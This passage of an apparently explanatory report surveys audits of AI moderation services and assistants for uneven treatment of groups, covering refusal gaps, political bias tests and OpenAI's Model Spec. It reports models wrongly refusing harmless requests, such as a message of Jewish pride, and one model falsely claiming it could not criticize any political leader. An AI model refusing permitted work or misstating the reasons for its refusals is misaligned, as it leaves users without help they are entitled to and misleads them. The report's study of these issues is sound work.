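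The gap between the top and bottom of the table may have causes other than bias. Many platforms protect people from attacks on their sexual orientation but not on their hobbies or causes, and a system that follows such a policy should score the two kinds of attack differently. The 125 names also included slurs, several of them racial or sexual, which probably raised the averages for those categories.

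Systems also disagreed about the same group, which neither point explains. For identical attacks on "woke people", average scores ranged from 0.417 with OpenAI's moderation service to 0.943 with Mistral's. For attacks on Christians, they ranged from 0.588 with GPT-4o and Perspective API to 0.970 with Mistral's service. A platform could offset Mistral's general strictness by setting a higher threshold, but differences between groups would be harder to correct. OpenAI's service scored attacks on Christians about 0.4 higher than attacks on "woke people", while Mistral's scored them almost the same. A progressive user and a conservative Christian could each find a service that seems to confirm their suspicions of bias.

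Fasching and Lelkes also worked out the score at which each system began labeling sentences hateful. Mistral's service flagged anything above 0.629, and OpenAI's threshold appeared to be 0.40. The general-purpose models had no single threshold, so two sentences with the same score could get different verdicts. Mistral Large, for example, began labeling sentences hateful at a score of about 0.4 when they concerned Christians and about 0.5 when they concerned Asians.

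The systems applied different rules to the friendly sentences. When a sentence praised Black people but referred to them with a slur, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores from 0.855 to 0.998, while OpenAI's service gave 0.018 to 0.142. Mistral's service scored praise for white nationalists above 0.99, and OpenAI's scored it 0.02. One approach treats certain words or groups as hateful regardless of the rest of the sentence, and the other relies on the overall sentiment. Either could be a sensible policy, but a platform that buys a moderation service may not know which one the service follows.

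Artificial sentences allow a clean comparison because only the group changes, but they leave out the sarcasm, coded language and quotation that make real posts hard to judge. People didn't rate the sentences, so the spread in scores shows that the systems apply different standards but not which standard is best. Fasching and Lelkes have since begun comparing the scores with human judgments, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*. The attacks were also far cruder than the post in Case 1, so the results don't show how any of these systems would score it.

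The systems are also out of date. Newer models have superseded all four general-purpose ones, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) is about the end of Google's tool. The specific scores should not guide anyone choosing a service now. Services may well still disagree, since each company still sets its own policy, but someone would have to repeat the test to find out.

### Missed attacks and wrongly flagged speech

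*Lost in Moderation* measured both kinds of error in 2024 by sending more than five million queries to five commercial services. The table gives its results for two collections of human-written text, each about half hateful and half acceptable. Civil Comments contains long comments with open abuse. The Social Bias Inference Corpus focuses on implied stereotypes.

| Service | Open abuse: acceptable text flagged | Open abuse: attacks missed | Implied hate: acceptable text flagged | Implied hate: attacks missed |
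|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Google's service caught nearly all the open abuse, but only by flagging more than half of the acceptable comments. All five services missed at least a fifth of the implied attacks.

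Even the best of these results would look worse on a real platform, where most posts are acceptable. Suppose 100 posts in 10,000 are hateful. At Amazon's rates for open abuse, the service would correctly flag 92 of them, but it would also flag about 740 acceptable posts. Almost nine in ten flags would be mistakes, even though the service would classify more than 90% of all posts correctly.

These mistakes often affect the groups that the rules are supposed to protect. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 machine-written examples about Jewish people, only 200 of which were hateful. When the auditors replaced a majority group's name with "gay" in otherwise identical sentences, scores rose by 0.24 on average. The training data probably explains much of this. In HateXplain, annotators applied the hate speech label to 85% of the sentences that contained a neutral name for a marginalized group.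 A model trained on such examples can do well by treating the name itself as a sign of hate speech.

The auditors then read 928 wrongly flagged texts and 1,086 missed attacks. Depending on the service, 6% to 27% of the wrongly flagged texts were neutral sentences that only named a group. Another 6% to 9% were replies that challenged hate speech, and up to 10% were reclaimed language. In Case 1, a trans woman who quotes the post to answer it repeats the words that other trans users want removed, so a system that relies on those words may delete her answer along with the post.

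Friendly words such as "lucky" and "brave" sometimes caused the services to miss attacks. But the auditors thought that 7% to 12% of the supposedly missed attacks were not hateful, so what counts as an error also depends on the annotators.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (November 2026) reports that the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for other groups. However, 8 of the 13 wrongly flagged statements contained reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. When the wording was the same for every group, differences in wrongful flagging mostly disappeared, but differences in missed attacks remained. The wrongful flagging seems to have been caused more by the slurs than by the group. This helps engineers look for a remedy, but it doesn't change the outcome for a Black user whose harmless post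 is removed.

The written policy may also be at fault. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested four moderation models on reclaimed slurs and examined their definitions of hate. Meta's Llama Guard 3 defines hate as speech that demeans or dehumanizes, so it would allow reclaimed slurs if it applied that definition faithfully. The policy for Google's ShieldGemma explicitly prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group. A Black user who greets a friend with a reclaimed slur seems to fall under both clauses, and the policy doesn't make clear which one takes precedence.

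### What else moves a score

If reclaimed words are acceptable only from members of the group, a moderation system needs to know who is speaking. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) tested whether the speaker's identity changes a verdict when it shouldn't. They introduced 3,000 sentences with phrases such as "The Jamaican person said", using five identities in turn. They also had a language model rewrite each sentence in a matching dialect.

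The introduction changed about 2% of GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, and the dialect changed between 8% and 11%. An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, changed its verdict on 20% or more of the dialect versions. Some of these changes may have been justified, because the rewriting did not always preserve the original meaning. One statement about wanting to shoot children became a British complaint that they needed a good bashing. The small effect of the introduction is more reliable, because the introduction left the sentence unchanged.

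Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, avoided the problem by using real tweets. They also studied what happens when companies replace human annotators with language models to save money. They had models including GPT-4 and Llama 3 label seven datasets and trained classifiers on the results. The classifiers wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than tweets in standard American English. Telling the labeling model which dialect it was reading made the classifiers put African-American English in categories such as "hate" and "abuse" more often.

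A model's score can also change when it is told to judge as a particular kind of person. Bernardelle, Fröhling and colleagues (2024), in *SUBDATA*, had three small language models adopt 20 far-left and 20 far-right personas and judge 25,000 statements about ten groups. The left-wing personas flagged more statements about every group, including Christians, men and white people. The researchers had expected them to flag more attacks on minorities, and the right-wing personas to flag more attacks on majorities. Mistral 7B, for example, flagged 20% of statements about Christians with left-wing personas and 17% with right-wing ones. The personas changed how strict the models were, with no sign that they made the models favor the persona's own side.

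Larger models did show favoritism. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 688 Reddit posts that annotators had labeled as hateful attacks on political groups. The table shows how many of these attacks Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested, classified as hateful.

| Target of the attack | Left-wing personas | Right-wing personas |
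|---|---|---|
| Left-wingers | 61% | 41% |
| Democrats | 65% | 49% |
| Right-wingers | 63% | 76% |
| Republicans | 56% | 68% |

Each persona judged the same posts, so differences within a row come from the persona. Right-wing personas were clearly more protective of their own side. Left-wing personas showed a less consistent pattern, recognizing attacks on left-wingers and right-wingers about equally often. On general hate speech, the personas hardly changed the models' overall accuracy, so a company that checked only accuracy would miss the effect.

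Platforms now give language models written policies. A policy that describes "transgenderism" as an ideology, or misgendering as violence, could plausibly move scores in a similar way to telling the model to think like a far-right activist, which no platform is likely to do. A company could test for this by having the model judge the same posts from opposing points of view, then send the disputed posts to human reviewers. It would need to be selective about what counts as a dispute, because when Civelli and colleagues gave the 688 political attacks to 400 personas of the largest model, at least one persona disagreed with the others on 96% of them.

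## What audits of assistants find when the groups are swapped

When an assistant refuses a request, it leaves no answer to score, so auditors count refusals instead. They write request templates with blanks for the groups, fill in each template twice with the groups swapped, and compare how often the assistant refuses each version. They use many templates because an assistant can answer the same request differently on another day, so a single pair proves little.

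### Two measures

Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, asked assistants for jokes that a member of one group might tell about another group. RR(A → B) is the share of requests an assistant refuses when the speaker belongs to group A and the joke is about group B. RR(B) is the share it refuses when the joke is about group B and the request names no speaker.

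- Refusal asymmetry is |RR(A → B) − RR(B → A)|, the gap between the two directions.
- The speaker effect, SE(A → B), is RR(A → B) − RR(B). It is positive if naming the speaker makes the assistant more cautious.

On average, four of the models refused 47% of requests for a lawyer's joke about a janitor and 20% of requests for a janitor's joke about a lawyer. The refusal asymmetry is the absolute difference between these rates, 27 percentage points. In relative terms, the models refused the first kind of request more than twice as often as the second.

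In the same four models, naming a janitor as the speaker lowered refusals of jokes about lawyers by about 12 percentage points, from about 32% with no named speaker to about 20%. Naming a lawyer as the speaker of a joke about janitors had no statistically significant effect in any model.

The two measures are connected:

RR(A → B) − RR(B → A) = [RR(B) − RR(A)] + [SE(A → B) − SE(B → A)]

The first bracket is the extra protection group B gets as a target, whoever is joking. The second is the difference that naming the speakers makes. If the lawyers' speaker effect was zero, the targets account for 15 of the 27 points (47 − 32) and the speakers for the other 12. An assistant that protects janitors from jokes follows a different policy from one that is stricter with lawyers who tell them, even if both produce the same gap.

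### Jokes about 33 groups

Kim and colleagues combined 80 templates with 33 identities in ten categories. Five models from 2024 and 2025 received 48,400 requests that named both a speaker and a target, and another 13,200 that named only a target. GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained the requested joke, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 97% of 1,540 sampled answers.

The table gives the refusal asymmetry in percentage points for the pair with the largest gaps in each of five categories.

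| Refused more often than the reverse | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy person about a poor person | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Able-bodied person about a physically disabled person | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| White person about a Black person | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Man about a woman | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |
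| Atheist about a Jewish person | 31.3 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 8.8 | 3.8 |

Many other pairs had much smaller gaps. The gap between Christians and atheists, for example, was about 3.5 points across the models. In the table, the religion gaps for GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok could be due to chance, as could Grok's gaps on wealth and sex.

According to the paper's summary, models refused jokes told by privileged speakers "up to 67.5% more often". That figure is in percentage points, because Claude refused 54 more of the 80 templates in one direction than in the other. The gap seems to come mostly from refusing jokes about poor people more often than jokes about wealthy people, since the speaker had no significant effect in any model for either direction of the wealth pair. Similarly, the only significant speaker effect for the race pair was in GPT-4o, which refused jokes about Black people 10 points more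 often when the speaker was identified as white.

When the speaker's identity had a significant effect on refusals, the effect did not always follow a ranking of groups by privilege. Claude was 20 points more likely to refuse a joke about bisexual people when the speaker was straight, but it was also 15 points more likely to refuse a joke about Christians when the speaker was Muslim. Gemini was 21 points less likely to refuse a joke about fat people when the speaker was skinny. Most models refused less often when people joked about their own group, including white people, for whom Claude's refusals fell by 36 points.

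Half of the templates are openly benign, such as a request for a lighthearted joke about someone's habits, and half are openly malicious, such as a request for a joke that attacks someone for being stupid. The gaps in the table combine both halves, which can hide opposite mistakes.

Excluding Grok, the models refused 73% of jokes by Christians about Muslims and 60% of jokes by Muslims about Christians. Half the requests were malicious, so even if the models refused all of those, they also wrongly refused at least 46% or so of the benign jokes about Muslims and 20% of the benign jokes about Christians. With lawyers and janitors, the problem was partly that the models refused too few malicious jokes. If they refused only 20% of janitors' jokes about lawyers, they wrote at least 60% of the malicious ones.

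Kim and colleagues want assistants to refuse malicious jokes and write harmless ones, whichever group the joke is about. A small gap doesn't show that an assistant does this, because one that refuses everything, or nothing, has no gap. Grok 4's small gaps outside race are therefore evidence that it treats groups consistently, but they don't show that it judges well which jokes to refuse.

Counting refusals also leaves out how an assistant refuses. When GPT-4o declined a white person's joke about a Black person, it refused outright 63% of the time. When it declined a Black person's joke about a white person, it refused outright 25% of the time and offered a substitute joke 47.5% of the time. A user who gets a milder joke loses less than one who gets a flat refusal, and may not feel accused of anything.

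### Insults with only the target changed

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, named no speaker and varied only the target group. They filled 800 templates with the names of 41 groups, producing 32,800 requests. One template asks for an essay on why members of the group should not hold important jobs at technology companies. All the requests were malicious, so differences in refusal rates show which groups an assistant is more willing to help someone attack.

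They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024. The table shows which targets led to the most and fewest refusals.

| Trait | Most refusals | Fewest refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Trans men and trans women | Men and women |
| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians and French people |
| Religion | Jewish people and Muslims | Taoists, followed by atheists and Christians |
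| Sexual orientation | Varied by model | Heterosexual people |

GPT-4o was an exception on gender, where its differences were not statistically significant, but in the joke study it had a 25-point gap between men joking about women and women joking about men. The two studies asked for different kinds of text, and only one named a speaker, so an assistant's gap on one task does not reliably predict its gap on another.

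When a request paired a group that models usually protected with one they didn't, as in "Mexican men", the refusal rate did not differ significantly from the rate for the more protected group alone. In the one case Khorramrouz and Levy checked, changing the wording of a group's name from "Jews" to "Jewish people" made no significant difference.

Trans users in Case 1 could take some comfort from the first row of the table, but these requests were for open abuse, so the results don't show how the same assistants would respond to a request for a calm essay arguing that trans women are men.

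### Why more refusals can mean less protection

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless prompts and how often they gave unsafe answers to toxic ones. The two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), so models that refused more harmless prompts were not generally safer on toxic ones.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts given an unsafe answer |
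|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Qwen did well on both measures and Airavata badly on both, so developers don't have to trade one kind of mistake for the other.

A model can refuse harmless prompts about a group and also give unsafe answers to prompts attacking it. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, its highest rate for any group. It gave unsafe answers to 0.19% of prompts attacking Jewish people, which is very low but was one of its higher rates. The related Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud of their Jewish heritage, on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 9% of toxic prompts about people with mental disabilities, the worst result for any model and group.

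Audits like this one have to account for differences between the groups' prompts. Suppose a model refuses 90% of toxic prompts and 10% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 70% of the prompts about group A are toxic but only 30% of those about group B are, the model refuses 66% of the prompts about A and 34% of those about B. The 32-point gap comes entirely from the prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas corrected for this by calculating each group's refusal rate as if every group had the same mix of prompts. The correction changed the estimates by at most about 2 points in the models they highlight, so the mix explains little of the unevenness they found.

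Mirrored requests avoid that problem, but auditors can still lose the evidence if they discard refusals before scoring the answers. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) examined this common step by asking three small models about everyday situations, such as renting a room to someone with a mental illness, and varying whether the person was American or North Korean. Only Llama 3.1 refused. On questions about how it would feel, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. On questions about what to do, it refused 58 prompts about North Koreans and 33 about Americans.

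The ratio between the two groups' refusal rates fell from 2.15 in the first set to 1.76 in the second, but the gap grew from 38 to 42 percentage points. Reporting only the ratio or only the gap could make the model look more or less even-handed than it was, so it is better to publish both refusal rates.

Kashif and colleagues then gave the refusals to seven tools for detecting bias, including word lists and language models acting as judges. None identified the refusal gap. Without the refusals, one word list rated the answers about North Koreans 2.16 times as biased as those about Americans. Including the refusals lowered the ratio to 1.95, because a polite "I can't assist" contains no biased words. Counting refusals therefore made the group that the model refused more often look better treated. Another list seemed to detect the gap, but only because it included the word "can", which matched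 part of "can't".

Software that searched for "can't" with a straight apostrophe missed 20 refusals that used a curly one, which lowered the ratio in the second set from 1.76 to 1.15. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusals by group alongside any bias in the completed answers, with a separate category for answers that begin with a disclaimer. The results would then include both a former believer who gets no sketch and a believer who gets a disrespectful one.

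### Advice about changing religion

An assistant can favor a group without refusing anything. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.5 and Grok 4.3. In each test, a simulated user says they have belonged to one religion all their life, feel drawn toward another, and want the assistant's thoughts. The study counted atheism and agnosticism among its 14 religions, which gave 182 ordered pairs.

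A language model rated each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Its ratings closely matched those of six people on a sample of 28 answers. For each religion, Israelsen and colleagues took the gap between the average rating of a model's answers about joining and the average for its answers about leaving, then averaged the gaps across religions. If a model's answers average 5 for joining a religion and 3 for leaving it, the gap for that religion is 2.

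Every model treated the two directions differently. On average they favored Catholicism, Sikhism and the Bahá'í faith, and disfavored atheism, agnosticism and Jehovah's Witnesses. The models disagreed about particular religions, and Grok 4.20 had the largest gaps. Anthropic's models tended to discourage changes of religion in general, while the others tended to encourage them.

The models usually encouraged people becoming atheists less than people giving up atheism. This is relevant to Case 2 because some former believers turn to assistants while deciding whether to leave. None of the models openly urged anyone to convert, though, and the study didn't measure whether an answer's tone changed what users did.

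Israelsen and colleagues decline to call the gaps bias. Some religions do not accept new members, and religions differ in what they require of converts. An assistant that mentions such obstacles for conversion in only one direction may be describing both conversions accurately. That can't justify every gap, but it means equal scores are not always the right goal.

### Swapping the viewpoint

The women and believers in Case 1 are less likely to complain about jokes than about an assistant that helps the other side argue better. Testing for this requires swapping viewpoints instead of groups.

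OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged one from each side. A language model scores the answers from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's slant;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
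- covering one side more fully than the other;
- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

OpenAI's models showed little bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions but a moderate amount on charged ones. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. Unjustified refusals were rare. GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models.

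The difference in results between liberal and conservative questions is harder to interpret than a gap between swapped names. One charged question about the US border asks why the country is "funding racist border militarization", while its counterpart says that the country is being invaded. OpenAI's models may be more easily swayed by liberals, or the liberal questions may be more provocative. OpenAI also wrote the rules that define bias and used one of its own models to grade the responses.

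Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* used a test that compares paired answers, and checked the results with OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed even though one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A grader that looks only at tone may miss this kind of refusal, such as when an assistant writes one side's essay but gives the other side a courteous overview of the debate.

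Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, studied more recent models on ordinary writing tasks before Sweden's election in September 2026. They combined 107 political proposals with 77 tasks, such as writing a speech or a social media caption. Each combination had three versions: one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. They sent 148,302 requests to six models between July 30 and August 12, 2026.

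Only 0.9% of the responses were refusals. The models mostly argued for whichever side the user requested. When the user called a proposal a bad idea, they argued against it 97% to 99% of the time, and when the user called it a good idea, they supported it 83% to 93% of the time. The proposals came from both the left and the right, so this gap doesn't favor either political side.

The neutral requests produced bigger differences. Bruinsma and colleagues scored the answers from −2 (entirely against the proposal) to +2 (entirely for it). Two of the proposals resemble the dispute in Case 1.

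| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |

Grok took the conservative side on both proposals. The other five models tended to support both, although one is progressive and the other conservative. The wording of the requests probably explains much of this. The paper's example of a neutral request is for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already leans toward yes. The five models supported the repeal almost as strongly as a third legal gender, so their support for the latter is weak evidence of a progressive slant.

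All six models came closest to the positions of the center-left Social Democrats, but the differences between parties were too small to be statistically reliable. A language model classified all the answers, and a planned check by human coders was not yet complete. Another 1,952 responses were blank, nearly nine in ten of them from DeepSeek. Almost all of DeepSeek's blanks had reached a length limit, so they probably weren't refusals, but they show why an audit has to report how it handled missing answers.

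### Criticism of political leaders

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found large differences in how often models refused political writing requests. In March 2026, the Board asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States either have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

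On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of requests about the permissive ones, but individual models differed greatly.

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% | 43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% | 29 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% | 28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0 |
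| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Google's two models had very different gaps, so the company that made a model does not determine its gap. The gap also varied with the kind of request. When the Oversight Board asked for yes-or-no opinions about leaders, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups of places. They refused more than 90% of requests involving violence, with little difference between the groups.

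Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers the Board requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. It refused all five against each of Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand and the crown prince of Saudi Arabia. Some of these refusals included the false claim that it could not criticize any political leader. A user who believes this claim will think the same rule applies to every leader. The Board warns that a model's explanation for a refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause.

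These gaps protect some of the world's most powerful people, so they don't fit the idea that assistants simply side with the vulnerable. They may instead reflect the risk to users. A flyer against the Thai king could get a protester in Thailand arrested, while one against King Charles is unlikely to do so in Britain. The models did refuse flyers more often than limericks, and some mentioned the danger to users. But the Board sent its requests from Australia, where neither flyer would be illegal.

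Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests to criticize Taiwan's authorities, compared with an average of 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Legal danger doesn't easily explain this either, since Taiwan has strong protections for speech. The model may have learned to treat anything related to China as sensitive.

### Three explanations for a gap

An audit can show that an assistant treats two groups differently, but explaining why is harder. The model may have learned to associate some groups with danger or victimhood, its developer may have chosen to protect some groups more, or the two requests may differ in a way that justifies different answers.

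Several findings suggest that these differences come from learned associations rather than developers' intentions. A developer trying to protect Jewish people would be unlikely to want its assistant to reject a message of Jewish pride. Kim and colleagues also asked models to judge a speaker's intentions. The models labeled the speaker malicious 73% of the time when a white speaker told a Black listener a joke about Chinese people, but 44% of the time when a Black speaker told a white listener the same joke. Neither person belonged to the group the joke was about, so the models seem to have relied on the race of the speaker and listener. A later version of Grok showed the same pattern, even though Grok 4 had mostly small refusal gaps.

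Training text can carry associations that no developer chose. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes research published in *Nature* on models trained partly on text that governments had influenced. When asked whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT said in English that it generally isn't considered one, but said in Chinese that the answer depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots. The Oversight Board made all its requests in English, so language can't explain its results, but associations from such text might.

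Assistants have high refusal rates for open attacks on trans people, Jewish people and Muslims, groups that often face such attacks. Deliberate protection is the natural explanation, since developers write rules against hateful content. It fits less well with the low refusal rates for attacks on Taoists, who are a small minority in most English-speaking countries. Models may give more protection to groups often mentioned in discussions of prejudice, which are not always the groups most at risk.

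Developers can also deliberately shape an assistant's viewpoints. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers behind the Swedish study, points out in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) that Elon Musk has said he wants Grok to reflect his own political views more closely. This makes it plausible that Grok's answers on gender result from a deliberate choice, but the answers alone don't prove it.

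Swapping the groups is most likely to produce a false comparison when the two requests involve different facts, as with converting between religions or protesting in different countries. Some of the joke templates have a milder version of this problem, since a joke about a poor person's spending habits touches on hardship and one about a wealthy person's usually doesn't. An audit can't settle whether that difference justifies different answers, because that depends on how much vulnerability should count.

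Better-designed audits could distinguish between the explanations. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) varied whether users stated their identity or only implied it through dialect, which helps separate a model's reaction to a label from its reaction to a group. The table lists four more tests and the result we would expect under each explanation.

| Test | Learned association | Deliberate protection from attacks | False mirror |
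|---|---|---|---|
| Use only harmless requests | The gap remains, because the group's name causes refusals | The gap mostly disappears | The gap disappears if the harmless versions really match |
| Invent two groups and describe one as persecuted | Little or no gap | More protection for the persecuted group | No gap, if the groups are otherwise alike |
| Ask people from both sides to compare the two requests without seeing the answers | They find no difference in meaning or facts | They find a difference only in the groups' vulnerability | They find a difference in meaning or facts |
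| Compare versions of a model from before and after safety training | Uneven judgments appear before it | The gap appears or widens after it | The gap may appear at either stage |

None of these tests is decisive alone. A model could have learned to protect any group described as persecuted without its developer intending this. Safety training can also pass on the unexamined preferences of the people who rate answers, so a gap that appears afterward may still be accidental. Before safety training, a model may refuse so little that auditors would have to compare its judgments of speakers instead of its refusals.

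The test with harmless requests takes the least work, and Kim and colleagues already have the templates for it. For Case 2, an auditor could ask for gentle jokes about the founders of several religions, then for harsh ones, and publish the refusal rates for each separately. A gap between religions on the gentle jokes would support the former believers' complaint. If the gap appeared only on the harsh jokes, the auditor would still need the developer's instructions and training records to find out whether anyone had intended it.

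## What developers and governments tell models to do

Developers' written instructions can help show whether they intended such gaps, and OpenAI's Model Spec is specific enough to compare with the audit results. Governments have also begun to tell developers what their models may favor.

### OpenAI's ban on hateful content

OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules rank highest and bind everyone. They are followed by rules that only OpenAI can change, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, then instructions from users, and finally guidelines, which the model can drop when the context suggests that the user would want it to. Mowshowitz compared the October 2026 version with the older text and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI also kept its red lines, a short list of uses it prohibits everywhere, including persecution and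 "targeted or scaled exclusion".

In the October 2025 version, the ban on hateful content is a root rule. It covers slurs, insults and any language that "demeans or dehumanizes" a protected group. OpenAI names race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability, then adds "etc.", so the model has to work out what else belongs on the list.

An exception covers answers that criticize, analyze or teach about hateful material without endorsing it. In one example, a user asks for propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites and wants to know why it is harmful. A good answer quotes a line from a 1930s leaflet, labels it as propaganda and explains how it dehumanizes people. A bad answer quotes the same line and adds only that it was a common slogan at the time. The model can therefore quote and criticize the post in Case 1 for a trans woman who wants help answering it, even though some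 moderation systems wouldn't let her publish as much.

Another of OpenAI's root rules lets the model translate, summarize or classify text that the user pastes in, even if the model would not be allowed to write it. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the material, so working on it adds little risk. The rule probably covers hateful posts, since OpenAI lists content moderation and annotation as legitimate uses.

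### Traits, not rankings

In the 2025 examples, the ban depends on whether a trait is on OpenAI's list. The model leaves "No white people" out of a roommate advertisement but includes "No parents" when asked, because race is on the list and parenthood isn't. It does this even though a parent with a small child may have a much harder time finding a room in Brooklyn than a white person does. The model also roasts the balding professor because baldness isn't on the list.

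OpenAI could have drawn up the list differently. American federal housing law, for example, bans discrimination against families with children as well as discrimination based on race or religion. Disability is an odd entry because not everyone has one. Everyone has a race, so the ban can protect white and Black people alike, but it is unclear whether an insult to able-bodied people would count as hateful.

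The ban applies even when the target consents. If the professor were gay and wanted insults about being gay, the model would apparently have to decline or keep the jokes gentle, even though he is both the target and the only reader.

In a separate root rule on fairness, OpenAI tells the model to apply "the same reasoning and standards across similar situations". For example, identical proofs of the Pythagorean theorem must get the same score whether the student is named Mike or Maria. The model should still discuss real differences between groups, such as differences in average test scores by ethnicity. The rule uses the "same standard" meaning of equal treatment and favors neither the larger group nor the more vulnerable one.

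Only one passage comes close to giving some groups more care. When the model describes "less mainstream" cultural, religious or political traditions, it should give context and represent the group with respect. The model might therefore describe followers of a small religion slightly more carefully than followers of a large one. But this guidance concerns descriptions, and users can override it.

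These rules are hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's large refusal gaps on race and wealth, since race should count in both directions and wealth isn't on the list. The wording gives more support to the gap on disability. OpenAI could still have intended the gaps, because it says the public document may leave out details. But it also says the document is fully consistent with its intended behavior, so training is the likelier source. *SpecEval* (2025) reports significant gaps between developers' promises and their models' behavior more generally.

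The fairness rule and the ban can also conflict. Suppose an assistant has written a harsh joke about one religion's followers, and a user asks for the same joke about another's. Writing it would satisfy the fairness rule but might break the ban. In 2025, OpenAI instructed models to "default to inaction" when two root rules conflict, which here means refusing. That makes sense if the danger is a weapon, but when two groups both claim harm, it settles every such conflict in favor of the group that doesn't want the text written.

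### Contested topics

OpenAI tells its models to answer from an objective point of view by default. On factual questions, a model should follow the evidence. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe the laws, norms and arguments without taking a side, but it should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that this leaves the model neutral on some subjects that people find morally offensive, and explains that an assistant's role is to "assist humanity, not to shape it".

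The model should still write one-sided arguments for users who ask. For instance, it should argue that Stalin was a good leader, while noting that his regime killed millions. Descendants of his victims could find that argument deeply hurtful, so hurt alone is evidently not a reason to decline.

OpenAI's 2025 text also includes an example in which a user asks for a one-word answer on whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war. OpenAI says the model should answer yes. It describes this as a clear answer that may offend some people, and treats a lecture on the question's complexity as a violation.

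The 2026 version is stricter about what counts as asking for a side. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can explicitly request a perspective, but the model should not infer one from what it thinks they want to hear. If an assistant remembers that a user is a conservative Christian and he asks whether trans women are women, it should give him the same balanced answer it would give a trans user. This prevents the assistant from pleasing both sides by telling people on each side what they already believe.

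To be balanced under OpenAI's 2025 text, a model should give each position attention in proportion to its acceptance and supporting evidence, but OpenAI doesn't say whose acceptance counts. On whether trans women are women, for example, acceptance of each position differs between doctors and the public, between generations, and between Sweden and Saudi Arabia.

### The two cases under OpenAI's rules

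The table applies the 2025 wording to six requests based on the two cases.

| Request | Likely answer | What the model still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| "Are trans women women?" | Describe the main positions | Whether the question is factual, moral or about basic rights |
| An essay arguing that trans women are men | Write it | Whether the claim itself demeans trans people |
| The same essay with slurs | Write it without the slurs | Little |
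| A translation of the post in Case 1, which the user has pasted in | Translate it | Little |
| A sketch mocking a religion's founder | Write it | Whether jokes about the founder become insults to his followers |
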